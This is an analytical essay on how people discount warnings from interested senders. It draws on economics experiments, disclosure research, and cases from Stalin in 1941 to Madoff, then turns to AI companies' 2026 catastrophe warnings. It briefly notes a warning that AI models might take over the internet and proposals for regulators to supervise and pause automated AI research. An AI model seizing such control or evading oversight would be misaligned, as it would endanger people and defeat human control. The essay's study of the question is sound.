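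Receivers who trust senders more than the theory predicts are not necessarily gullible, since senders may also be more honest than it predicts. Average earnings on both sides were in fact very close to the prediction. A better test is whether senders shifted receivers' choices on average. In the earlier example of the engineer who says only "low" or "high", the mayor spends 15 in the 30 percent of cases where he says "low" and 65 in the other 70 percent. That averages 50, exactly what she would have spent without an engineer, so his advice changes when she spends more but not her average spending. *A Laboratory Test of the No-Policy-Bias Implication of the Crawford-Sobel Game* applied this test to Cai and Wang's data and found that receivers failed it in every version of the experiment, meaning that senders could systematically fool them.

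Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, replicated the finding that senders are more honest than theory predicts, this time with Taiwanese participants. The effect also depends on how hard the game is. When they cut the number of possible states from five to three, behaviour came closer to the theory.

That detail fits one of the two explanations that Lafky, Lai and Lim compare. The first is that some people have preferences the theory leaves out, such as a dislike of lying, and the second is that they think only a few steps ahead. The theory assumes that the engineer keeps inflating his figures and the mayor keeps correcting them until exact figures mean nothing. People who stop after a step or two leave some information in the reports, and a speaker fools a listener who stops a step earlier than he does.

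The findings from the games and the persuasion studies can be reconciled because they rest on different comparisons. The contractor's warning should multiply the mayor's odds by 1.5, and the inspector's should multiply them by 9. Suppose she responds correctly to the inspector but multiplies by 4 for the contractor, raising her estimate from 2 percent to 7.5. A psychologist who compared her reactions to the two men would correctly report that she discounts interested senders, while an economist who compared her 7.5 percent with the 3 percent that the contractor's warning justifies would correctly report that she trusts them too much.

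### Telling people about the conflict of interest

If listeners discount too little, the obvious remedy is to disclose the sender's stake to them. In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether disclosure works, using games in which one person advised another on a number, such as the value of the coins in a jar. The adviser had better information but earned more if the other person guessed too high.

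Listeners did not discount the advice enough even when they knew about the adviser's incentive. Worse, disclosure made the advice more biased. Imagine a jar worth 20 dollars. Without disclosure the adviser says 24, the listener takes off 2 and guesses 22. With disclosure the adviser says 28, the listener takes off 4 and guesses 24. She is twice as suspicious as before, and twice as far from the truth. (These figures are invented to show the mechanism.)

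Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined two reasons why advisers behave this way. One is strategic, since an adviser who expects a discount raises his figure to offset it. The other is moral, in that he feels freer to pursue his own interests once he has warned the listener.

The listeners' half of the problem has several likely causes. Cain argues in a doctoral dissertation that people picture a conflict of interest as deliberate corruption, so they stop worrying when they find no sign of it, even though much of the bias is unconscious. People also make exceptions for those they know. Many patients accept that gifts sway doctors in general, but few can imagine it of their own doctor. Finally, people find it hard to forget a number once they have heard it. In an experiment that Cain describes, people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone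 number, treated the sum as a date, and then guessed when Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe. Those with higher sums tended to guess later dates.

Disclosure can even raise trust. Cain cites research in which managers who volunteered bad news about future earnings gained credibility, at least for a while. An adviser who discloses a stake may likewise seem frank, or seem involved enough to know the subject well.

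The claim that disclosure backfires is more disputed than the claim that listeners under-correct. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when listeners got feedback and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found the same when listeners could punish bad advice, as did Sah when advisers worked under a strong norm of putting clients first. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. Because Koch and Schmidt told advisers almost exactly what the right answer was, many advisers gave figures they knew to be false, and the feedback then exposed them.

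Cain is defending his own result, but his reply is a good one, and Church and Kuang concede part of it. In their experiment, a listener who chose to punish a bad adviser always succeeded, but they accept that outside the laboratory it may be hard to tell bias from bad luck. Disclosure can probably improve or worsen advice, depending on whether anyone will find out that the advice was slanted. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy gave advisers in a coin-jar experiment a reputation to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

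Disclosing a conflict of interest does little to help people judge warnings of AI catastrophe. The person giving the warning may sincerely believe an exaggerated figure, and listeners may wait decades to find out whether it was right. A company that discloses its financial stake before a warning tells listeners little they had not already guessed, and gives its own staff an excuse to press harder. Some of the problems that disclosure causes in laboratory experiments should matter less here, though. Cain and Banker describe experiments in which people followed suspect advice because refusing it would look like an accusation, and this pressure eased when they could decline without the adviser seeing. It might affect a minister meeting a chief executive, but is unlikely to affect someone reading the company's website.

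The experiments suggest that listeners are bad at judging how much to discount a biased estimate, so disclosure is more useful as a prompt to consult someone else, as the mayor could consult the inspector.

### From persuasion to rare disasters

Few of these experiments involve a warning, and the typical participant is a student with nothing at stake beyond a small payment or course credit. This matters because stakes change what people attend to. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, gave participants two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable speaker. Those who expected to discuss the topic later were influenced by the number of arguments rather than by the speaker's likability, while those who expected to discuss something else were influenced by whether they liked him. People who feel personally threatened by a disaster might therefore look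 past the warner to the evidence. But the evidence about AI is technical and much of it is inside the companies, so even motivated listeners may be unable to assess it and have to judge the warner instead.

*Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (Horne, 2024) varied who delivered a warning, though the danger was only false news. In May 2023, 2,049 American users of Facebook or Twitter each read eight posts, four of them false. Most participants saw the false posts with a warning label from the platform, other users, fact-checkers or an AI tool. All four kinds of label reduced trust in the false posts, and the AI tool's label reduced it modestly more than the others. A distrusted warner was less effective here but still useful. The platforms' labels worked even though participants, on average, distrusted the platforms.

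The ranking of the four is tentative, since earlier studies had put fact-checkers ahead of machines. A more reliable finding is that trust in a post was only weakly correlated with willingness to share it (0.3). Labels from other users lowered trust without significantly changing what people said they would share. If belief is a weak guide to a precaution as easy as not sharing a post, opinion scales are a poor guide to whether a government would evacuate a town.

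Almost all these studies also measure opinions within minutes, while a warning of a rare disaster may have to last for years. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, found that readers discounted material from untrustworthy sources at first, but later came to accept it as they stopped associating the content with its source. A warning or reassurance from someone with a stake in the matter might therefore become more persuasive after people have forgotten who gave it.

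These experiments differ most from AI warnings in how much the sender knows. In the coin-jar and sender-receiver games, the adviser knows much more than the listener, who only has to correct for the adviser's biased motives. In *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) varied expertise and bias separately, using mechanics of differing skill who were friends of a used car's buyer, its seller or neither, and found that expertise amplifies a source's effect. A mechanic can look under the bonnet, but even a perfectly honest expert may not know how dangerous an AI system that nobody has built yet would be. A listener could therefore correct exactly for the expert's motives and still give the warning too much or too little weight.

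## Accurate warnings from enemies, allies and competitors

Participants in the laboratory studies risked a few dollars on a stranger's advice. Outside the laboratory, a dictator, several governments and a financial regulator have received accurate warnings from senders with something to gain, and most did too little in response. Hostility alone does not explain this, because recipients have sometimes accepted warnings from their enemies and rejected warnings from their own side.

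### Stalin and the German invasion

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941 with more than three million troops. By one count, the Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, had received 87 separate, credible intelligence warnings during 1940 and 1941, according to *What Stalin Knew* (Steury, 2006), a review of the book of the same name by the retired CIA officer David Murphy. The warnings came from Britain, the United States, Soviet spies and even the German ambassador in Moscow.

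The best-known warning came from Winston Churchill, who in April 1941 sent Stalin a short message about German troop movements. He cited a trusted agent's report that Germany had begun moving three armoured divisions from Romania to southern Poland when it thought it had secured Yugoslavia, then cancelled the move after a coup in Belgrade. Churchill did not mention an invasion or give a date, and he left Stalin to work out what the movements meant. The "agent" was a cover story for decrypted German signals, which Churchill could not reveal, so he could offer no evidence that Stalin could check.

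Stalin had reasons to distrust Churchill. *Grand Delusion* (2013), a blog review of Gabriel Gorodetsky's history of the same name, notes that Britain had tried to thwart the Bolshevik revolution, refused to commit to a defence pact, supported Finland in its war against the Soviet Union and planned to bomb the Soviet oil fields at Baku. Britain also stood to gain enormously if the Soviet Union entered the war, so Churchill would have wanted to send a warning whether or not Hitler was about to attack. Stalin was therefore right to give the warning little weight, but he had no grounds for treating it as evidence that Germany would not attack.

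Stalin's own agents had no such motive. Those run by Pavel Fitin, the head of Soviet foreign intelligence, reported on the German plans right up to the invasion. When a source inside the German air force sent word in mid-June that preparations were complete, Stalin wrote on the report that the man was a "disinformer".

German deception helped Stalin to think so. Berlin explained the build-up by saying that the troops had moved east to escape British bombing and to hide preparations for invading Britain. Murphy's book reprints two letters in which Hitler gives Stalin this explanation and promises on his honour as head of state not to attack. Steury accepts that some may question the letters' authenticity, but finds them hard to dismiss. Stalin could also read the build-up as pressure, in which case Germany would make demands before doing anything else.

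Steury argues that once Stalin was convinced of a conspiracy to mislead him, he took the slightest ambiguity or hint of an ulterior motive as confirmation. This is an extreme form of the independence problem. Eighty-seven warnings from separate sources should overcome almost any doubt, but a recipient who believes that one conspiracy is behind them all has in effect received a single warning, and he takes each new one only as evidence that the plot is larger.

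On the evening of 21 June a German soldier named Alfred Liskow, a communist who had worked in a furniture factory, swam across the River Bug and told Soviet border troops that the attack would begin at dawn. By deserting, he risked about as much as an individual can to send a signal. That risk counts as evidence only if the deserter is acting for himself, because generals who plant a deserter risk only one soldier. Another German had crossed the line earlier with similar news, and General Georgy Zhukov later recalled Stalin asking whether German generals had sent that man to provoke a conflict.

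The deserters did have some effect. Shortly after midnight Moscow warned the frontier districts of a possible surprise attack and ordered them to avoid provocative action. The warning came too late to help many units. Soviet officials used Liskow in their propaganda, arrested him in January 1942 and later sent him to Siberia, where he disappeared.

Stalin thought it was dangerous to act sooner, because a visible mobilisation might start the war he was trying to postpone. For the same reason, he let German aircraft fly reconnaissance missions deep into Soviet territory.

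### What Stalin believed

Historians disagree about why Stalin was so unprepared. A former Soviet officer who writes under the name Viktor Suvorov argues that Stalin was preparing his own attack when Hitler struck first. Few specialists accept this. Steury points out that the Soviet army was badly equipped and weakened by purges. Another review of Gorodetsky's *Grand Delusion*, in Publishers Weekly, credits him with refuting Suvorov's related claim that Stalin signed the 1939 pact to prepare for a revolutionary war.

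Gorodetsky portrays Stalin as rational and level-headed. In his account, Stalin feared a German attack but expected to strike a bargain with Berlin over spheres of influence, and reasoned that Hitler would not make the mistake of fighting on two fronts. A reviewer in Reviews in History praises Gorodetsky's reconstruction of the information that reached Stalin but disputes his account of Hitler's motives.

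Haslam (2000), in *Stalin and the German invasion of Russia 1941*, doubts that Stalin acted rationally. By Haslam's estimate, Stalin wiped out two-thirds of the officer corps while Hitler was making his bid for Europe (other estimates are much lower). He also executed his best foreign intelligence officers, and so had no contact with his agents in London throughout 1940. Haslam thinks Stalin distrusted all capitalist states for ideological reasons, and that subordinates who were afraid to disagree reinforced this distrust. It persisted even after Britain became an ally, and in October 1942 Stalin wrote that Churchill seemed to be aiming at a Soviet defeat.

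According to Publishers Weekly's review of *What Stalin Knew*, Murphy instead argues that Stalin knew virtually everything for many months before the attack. Steury agrees that Stalin alone was responsible for ignoring the intelligence, but thinks Murphy counts too much of it as warning. German troop movements in July 1940, for instance, may have had nothing to do with an attack. Steury also doubts that anyone can settle the debate, because it depends on what Stalin believed rather than on what he said or did.

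The disagreement matters for anyone who wants to know whether a better warning would have worked. If Gorodetsky is right, it might have, especially if it had explained why Hitler would accept a war on two fronts. If Haslam is right, probably no sender could have got through. On either account British hostility cannot be the main cause, because Stalin also rejected reports from people who worked for him. (Israeli commanders in 1973 and 2023, and NASA managers before the Challenger launch in 1986, likewise set aside warnings from their own side.)

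### Ukraine and the memory of Iraq

In the winter of 2021–22 the United States and Britain gave friendly governments unusually specific warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine. On 17 February 2022 the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, told the United Nations Security Council that Russia had massed more than 150,000 troops around Ukraine and would attack in the coming days. He expected Russia to manufacture a pretext, hold theatrical emergency meetings in Moscow, strike with missiles and bombs, and then advance on targets that included Kyiv. The invasion began a week later.

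President Volodymyr Zelensky's government and French defence intelligence doubted until the last hours that Russia would launch a full-scale invasion. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service said afterwards that his service had been confident two weeks beforehand that it would happen. But on 16 February the service told a parliamentary committee that Russia was ready to attack but had not yet given the order. Its head was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave overland.

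Many people blame Iraq for the doubts about the 2022 warning. In February 2003 Colin Powell, then Secretary of State, presented intelligence on Iraqi weapons of mass destruction to the same Security Council. The United States invaded Iraq six weeks later, and the weapons turned out not to exist. Blinken raised the comparison himself, acknowledging that some people were recalling earlier intelligence that "did not bear out", and said he had come "not to start a war, but to prevent one". His argument was that the motive was different. The US government had wanted a war in 2003 and needed a case for it, but even a listener who remembered this could see that it had less to gain from a false alarm in 2022.

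Iraq probably explains less of the French doubt than it seems to. Most of the senior French officials of 2022 had been far from power in 2003, and the others had since received almost twenty years of reliable American and British help against terrorism. General Thierry Burkhard, the chief of the French defence staff, gave *Le Monde* a different reason, saying that French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would be monstrously expensive and that Russia had other options. An unnamed German official said before the invasion that Berlin had the same intelligence as Washington and London but read it slightly differently. Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, thought that some European governments had too much invested in diplomacy.

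None of these explanations requires anyone to have thought the Americans were lying. Commercial satellites could photograph the troops but not reveal Putin's intentions, and the allies disagreed mostly about the intentions. Burkhard's analysts reasoned, much as Stalin did in Gorodetsky's account, that an attack would be a blunder and so the other side would not attack. Both were broadly right about the blunder, since Hitler lost his war and Putin failed to take Kyiv. A government can make this mistake without distrusting the source of a warning, and can go on making it after seeing all of the source's evidence.

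Publicly accepting the warnings would have harmed Ukraine immediately. In January Zelensky complained that talk of imminent war was causing panic and hurting the economy, and he later said that warning the public earlier would have cost Ukraine 7 billion dollars a month. But Ukrainian commanders moved aircraft and air defences shortly before the first strikes, so his public doubts are a poor guide to how seriously the government as a whole took the danger.

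### American warnings to Russia and Iran

In December 2017 the CIA told Russia that a group linked to Islamic State was planning attacks in St Petersburg, including one on the Kazan Cathedral. The FSB, Russia's domestic security service, arrested the suspects, and Putin called President Donald Trump to thank him and the agency. Relations were poor, as the United States had imposed sanctions on Russia over Crimea and accused it of interfering in the 2016 election. Two years later Putin thanked Trump again, for a tip about attacks planned for the New Year holidays.

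In March 2024 the United States warned Russia that extremists were planning an attack in Moscow, and President Putin called the warning blackmail. The US embassy's public alert named no venue, but the *Washington Post* reported after the attack that American officials had privately named Crocus City Hall, where the gunmen struck, as a possible target. The director of the FSB, Russia's security service, said that the information had been general. The United States had an interest in showing that it had given useful help, and Russia had an interest in showing that it had not missed a clear warning.

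Unlike in 2017, the United States was now arming Ukraine against Russia. The embassy had published its alert eight days before voting opened in a presidential election, so Russian officials could easily present it as an attempt to frighten voters. The alert covered 48 hours, which passed without an attack. On the day of the alert, the FSB also announced that it had killed militants planning to attack a Moscow synagogue, and some officials may have concluded that they had already dealt with the threat.

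On 3 January 2024 two bombs in the Iranian city of Kerman killed more than 90 people who had come to commemorate General Qassem Soleimani, whom an American drone strike had killed four years earlier. Islamic State claimed the attack. Three weeks later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the United States had privately warned Iran beforehand, and American officials told the paper that the warning was specific enough about place and timing to be useful. The attack is weak evidence that Iran ignored an enemy's warning, though people often cite it as an example. Iranian security officers may have believed the warning, searched for the bombers and missed them.

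A 2015 directive requires American intelligence agencies, with some exceptions, to warn anyone, including foreigners, whom they know to be the target of a planned killing. The rule should make warnings more credible, because recipients have less reason to suspect a political motive when an agency has to warn everyone in danger. This helps only if recipients know about the rule and believe that the agency follows it. The rule may also produce more false alarms, since an agency that could be blamed for keeping quiet will pass on weaker reports.

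### Harry Markopolos and the SEC

Bernard Madoff ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with the money of later ones, until it collapsed in December 2008. Harry Markopolos, who worked for a competing investment firm in Boston until 2004, sent versions of the same complaint about Madoff to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2000, 2001 and 2005. In the 2005 version, he listed about 30 red flags and called a Ponzi scheme a "highly likely" explanation for Madoff's improbably steady returns. He thought *front running*, trading ahead of customers' orders, was unlikely.

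Some of the SEC staff thought first about what Markopolos wanted. Insurance Journal's *Documents Reveal How SEC Botched Madoff Securities Investigations* (2009) quotes one investigator who had "qualms" about a self-described independent fraud analyst. It also quotes Peter Lamore, an examiner who had spent much of that spring and summer in Madoff's offices. Lamore wrote that Markopolos's motives were "to make money by uncovering the alleged fraud" and that he was on a fishing expedition. Lamore told the SEC Office of Inspector General (2009) that he had also worried that Markopolos might be after Madoff's trading secrets. He had written "We cannot reveal Bernie's strategy to this guy" on his copy of the complaint.

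The Inspector General, David Kotz, asked Lamore why a wish for money should count against a man who would be paid only if the fraud was real. Lamore agreed that it shouldn't. At a hearing in September 2009, printed in the Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010), Kotz added that the potential bounty applied only to front running, so someone motivated by money would have pushed that explanation, which Markopolos called unlikely.

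Kotz was mostly right, because a bounty hunter gains only if the authorities confirm what he reports, whereas Churchill gained if Stalin believed him, whether or not the warning was true. But a bounty hunter's interests still differ somewhat from the regulator's. If he loses almost nothing when a tip is wrong, he has reason to send many and let the regulator sort them out, which can fairly be called a "fishing expedition". A regulator who suspects this should check his record. The SEC's Boston office described Markopolos as a man with very good sources who could be credulous. Some of his earlier tips had led to very good cases and others to nothing, which is a better record than most strangers can offer.

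Simona Suh, the staff attorney on the case, told the SEC Office of Inspector General that she gave little thought to Markopolos's motives. She was concerned that he had no first-hand knowledge of the fraud and was in substance arguing that the returns were too good to be true. That was a reasonable concern, but it set a very high bar. Kotz, the inspector general, asked the investigators what more an outsider could have supplied, short of a confession from Madoff.

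The SEC also mishandled warnings from people who had much less to gain. A respected hedge fund manager raised similar doubts in 2003. In 2004 examiners found internal e-mails in which employees of another firm worked out, step by step, why Madoff must be misrepresenting his options trading. Those employees were writing to one another, like the overheard students in Walster and Festinger's experiment, and wanted nothing from the SEC. The e-mails led to an examination, but it did not uncover the fraud. Suspicion of Markopolos therefore cannot be the main reason the SEC missed it.

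The staff's beliefs before they read any complaint are a more likely explanation. Crossing Wall Street's *How the SEC Failed* quotes the Inspector General's finding that enforcement staff "almost immediately expressed skepticism and disbelief". According to Cooley's *Inspector General Concludes Madoff Investigation Bungled and Bungled and Bungled and Bungled*, Madoff did not fit their "profile" of a Ponzi schemer. The staff also checked Markopolos's claims against Madoff's own statements. Markopolos put the fund at 20 to 50 billion dollars, and Lamore wrote "Wrong" in the margin because Madoff had told the examiners it was about 8 billion. Madoff had far more at stake than Markopolos did, so the staff should have discounted Madoff's reassurances instead.

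*Submission on Behalf of Meaghan Cheung*, written by her lawyers at Morvillo Abramowitz, maintains that Cheung, who supervised the investigation, took the complaint seriously and acted on it at once. According to the submission, the examiners told her that they could refute most of it from their recent visit, Madoff's largest client vouched for him, and her branch was short of staff. Her lawyers had an interest in defending her, but the e-mails support part of this account. Lamore did tell colleagues that these were "basically the same allegations" as before, although he later admitted that his team had examined front running and never considered a Ponzi scheme.

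It is harder to excuse the failure to check. Kotz testified that a single telephone call or letter to one of the independent bodies that record trades would have exposed Madoff, because he was not making the trades he reported. In an e-mail of December 2005, Markopolos offered to send what he thought were the quickest ways to find out, and to let the SEC copy a file several inches thick. (He mentioned in the same message that he might be in New York for a tax case under a bounty programme, which can't have helped.)

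### What separates the warnings that recipients heeded

| Warning | How specific | Motive the recipient saw | Cost of acting | What the recipient did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churchill to Stalin, April 1941 | Troop movements, no date | Drawing the Soviet Union into the war | Might provoke Germany | Dismissed it |
| Soviet agents to Stalin, 1940–41 | German plans and preparations | Disinformation | Might provoke Germany | Dismissed them |
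| Liskow to Soviet border troops, June 1941 | Attack at dawn | Provocation by German generals | Might provoke Germany | Sent a late, partial alert |
| US and Britain to Kyiv, 2021–22 | Forces, stages and targets | Little suspicion of motive | Panic and economic loss | Doubted it in public, prepared in part |
| US and Britain to Paris and Berlin, 2021–22 | Forces, stages and targets | For some, a repeat of Iraq | Giving up on diplomacy | Doubted it until shortly before the invasion |
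| CIA to Russia, December 2017 | Enough to find the suspects | None that Russia mentioned | A few arrests | Arrested the suspects |
| US to Iran, January 2024 | Place and timing, according to US officials | Unknown | Tighter security at one event | Unknown; the attack succeeded |
| US to Russia, March 2024 | Moscow concerts within 48 hours; reportedly the venue | Destabilising Russia | Guarding or closing venues | Dismissed it in public |
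| Markopolos to the SEC, 2005 | About 30 red flags | A bounty, or Madoff's secrets | A telephone call or letter | Investigated, but never verified the trades |

Hostility alone does not explain why some warnings in the table were acted on and others were not. Russia acted on a warning from a country it regarded as an adversary, while Stalin rejected warnings from his own spies, and France and Germany doubted their allies. Hostility may still have contributed. The two American warnings to Russia are the closest comparison, and relations were much worse in 2024 than in 2017. But the later warning was also public, badly timed for the Kremlin and harder to act on, so nobody can tell how much of the difference in Russia's response was due to hostility.

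The amount of detail doesn't separate them either. Blinken described an invasion stage by stage, and Liskow gave the time of the attack. The details in the St Petersburg tip were more useful because they let the recipient test the warning by acting on it. Police who follow a named suspect soon learn whether he has explosives. Only the invasion itself could confirm Blinken's account of Putin's intentions. Many warnings about AI systems that nobody has built yet are more like Blinken's, since they don't give officials anything comparable to investigate.

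The SEC is the exception, because it could have checked the claim it received and did not. It also breaks the pattern in the other cases, where recipients were readier to act when acting demanded less of them. Stalin risked a war by mobilising and Zelensky risked his economy, while the FSB had only to make some arrests. The SEC would have had to do even less. Suppose that writing to the record-keepers and reading their replies would have used 10,000 dollars of staff time and saved investors 1 billion. By the cost-loss rule, the letter was worth sending if the chance of fraud was above one in 100,000. No suspicion about a bounty could have pushed a reasonable estimate below that, so this is the clearest case of mistaken discounting in the table.

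Whether the recipients could think of a plausible deception explains the cases better. Stalin could dismiss the warnings as a British plot and the German troops as a bluff. Paris and Berlin could also dismiss Russia's troops as a bluff, and Putin could point to the election. In 2017, by contrast, it was hard to see what Washington would gain by having Russia arrest supporters of Islamic State. But people can nearly always invent a hidden motive for a warning they have already decided to reject. The story about Markopolos stopped making sense as soon as Kotz asked Lamore to explain it, which suggests that nobody had examined it closely at the time. A deception story may therefore be a result of disbelief as often as a cause of it.

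A warner's track record has the most mixed effect on whether a warning is believed. The intelligence errors about Iraq gave sceptics a reason to doubt American intelligence, but French officials still trusted it about terrorism. Washington and Moscow each had reason to take the other's counter-terrorism tips seriously. Russia warned the FBI in 2011 about Tamerlan Tsarnaev, and the FBI investigated him and found nothing. In 2013 he and his brother bombed the Boston Marathon. Putin publicly thanked the United States for tips in 2017 and 2019, but he still called its next warning, in March 2024, blackmail.

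A handful of chosen cases cannot prove a general rule. Several of the nine rows overlap, and only one is a clear success. That one is public because Putin chose to announce it, and there may be many quiet arrests that neither government has mentioned. The cases were also chosen because the warnings were accurate, which leaves out every occasion on which a recipient was right to distrust a sender with a stake in the matter. One such occasion was Powell's presentation in 2003, a specific and alarming warning from a government that wanted to be believed. France and Germany opposed the war it was meant to justify. Anyone in Paris who used that experience to judge Blinken in 2022 was relying on a case in which doubt had served France well.

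## Warnings from AI companies and the suspicion of self-interest

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, and wrote that it and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the whole industry to slow down. He warned that in six to twelve months AI models might be able to take over the entire internet. Both companies were hoping to sell shares to the public in trillion-dollar offerings, and sceptics suggested that the warnings were meant to help sell the shares.

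The journalist Judd Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was restraining its own work. But Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, said of the many people at Anthropic and OpenAI who call their models very dangerous, "I think we should believe them".

### What the companies might gain

The simplest suspicion is that AI companies warn of danger to advertise their products. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, published in Fortune, the communication professor Michael Serazio (2026) argues that a technology able to wipe out civilisation can presumably also handle routine office tasks such as e-mail. Investors who have put in hundreds of billions of dollars also need to believe that they are buying something extraordinarily powerful. On this account, a company would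 talk about extinction whether or not it was likely, so its warning would have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Two pieces of evidence count against this suspicion, though neither is strong. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down their fears in the press to sound sensible. If he is right, they are more alarmed than they say in public, whereas someone using fear as advertising would exaggerate it. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that company leaders were only a little too optimistic about progress, while almost everyone else expected too little. But he scored predictions about AI's capabilities, and a company could predict those accurately and still exaggerate the danger.

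Another charge is *regulatory capture*, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that too many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity. David Sacks, who was advising the White House on AI, replied that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Axios' *New AI battle*. A law that made every developer spend 20 million dollars a year on safety tests, for example, would barely affect a company with sales of 10 billion, but would force a start-up with 5 million in the bank to close.

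Sacks had interests of his own. The White House wanted a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which Anthropic opposed, and Axios noted that he and others on the White House's AI team came from wealthy Silicon Valley circles. The rules that companies request are a better test than anyone's motives. In September 2026, Clark and 21 other researchers published a paper on AI systems that build better AI systems. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reported in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협* that they proposed requiring companies to report how much of their research they have automated, having regulators station permanent supervisors inside the companies, and creating a way to cut back or pause development that fails safety standards. Those rules would weigh most heavily on the largest developers, so they seem poorly suited to shutting out small rivals, though a company in the lead might still welcome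 a pause that kept others from catching up.

Another version of the charge doesn't assume a plot. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, leads to decisions that make the technology less transparent and more concentrated. Honest people can propose rules that happen to favour big companies. Such favouritism would be a good objection to the rules, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

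A third suspicion is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI already does. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' complaint that speculative scenarios crowd out discussion of discrimination, privacy and labour rights. A company facing copyright lawsuits, for example, would benefit if newspapers wrote about rogue superintelligence instead.

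So far the public does not seem very distracted. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that even in late September, when Coxon's and Amodei's warnings were fresh, 52 percent of Americans were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents doing so. Caroline Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes another poll from that month, in which eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise both protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Lawmakers have limited time, though, so the charge of distraction may be truer of parliaments than of the public.

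Companies might also warn to protect themselves in court. American investors can sue a company whose prospectus leaves out a serious risk, so lawyers have good reason to list anything that could go wrong. A company about to sell shares would therefore mention catastrophe whether its executives thought it likely or only possible. This motive is much weaker outside the prospectus. A bystander hurt by an AI system never agreed to take the risk, and an essay by the chief executive predicting that kind of harm would help the bystander's lawyers argue that the company had foreseen it.

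### Three replies

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, considers the first three of these motives, but not liability, and calls all the stories "clearly false". He argues that experts without ties to the companies are just as worried, that the leaders said the same things before they had companies, and that a plot of this kind would be incredibly stupid.

For the first reply, Alexander cites a survey of researchers and the careers of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning. He writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, which isn't quite right about Hinton, who had to leave Google in 2023 to speak freely. The third winner, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. If owning such a company were enough to make someone predict doom, he would predict it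 too. Self-interest could also explain his reassurance, since he may want to avoid regulation, but a motive that can explain both the warning and the reassurance doesn't explain either very well.

However, Hinton and Bengio are not wholly independent of the companies. Both signed the September paper, along with OpenAI's chief scientist, a Meta vice-president and Clark. The argument also relied on Anthropic's own figures for the share of its approved code written by AI, which rose from single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. An academic who is alarmed by those figures is relying partly on the company's account of itself.

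Warnings from people in other professions add more evidence, because their training and careers differ from those of AI researchers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) summarises a survey of American national security professionals, including former under secretaries and retired senior officers. A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate in the pursuit of global AI leadership. The survey is not free of interest either, since it had support from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

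Alexander's second reply rests mostly on Amodei's record. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Amodei was discussing the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told an interviewer that he hoped to make competing organisations cooperate on safety. That year Page Hedley, an adviser he had hired, gave OpenAI's executives a presentation on how to avoid a catastrophic arms race. Hedley remembers that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win, which suggests that Brockman did not see safety warnings as a way to do either.

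This is strong evidence that Amodei did not invent his fears to sell shares. It answers the suspicion of a reporting bias, that he says what he does not believe, but not that of a knowledge bias, that his sincere beliefs are skewed. People who thought in 2013 that AI might transform or end the world were far more likely than others to start AI companies, and investors were more likely to back founders who sincerely talked that way. This selection could produce an industry full of honest people who overestimate how powerful their technology will become. Someone who has held a view for 13 years can also choose to start emphasising it when doing so is useful.

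The claim that the plot would be stupid is the weakest of the three. Frightening the public has hurt AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders has responded with plans for legislation to pause AI development, and most Americans want companies to slow down. But a company that loses support among voters may make up for it by attracting investors and recruits. Axios thought that Anthropic's stance on regulation might attract researchers who care about safety without helping the company in Washington. Companies also adopt bad strategies fairly often, so a plan's stupidity is only modest evidence that no company is following it.

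Serazio writes that the warnings can be "both alarmist and advertising", and that they help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends it. He does not claim that they are false. This is probably the most defensible version of the suspicion, and Alexander's evidence about sincerity doesn't refute it. But it gives a recipient no reason to believe the danger is smaller than he thought before hearing the warning. A company that profits from its warnings and sincerely believes them deserves more attention than one that only profits, but less than an assessor with no financial stake.

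### Two surveys of AI researchers

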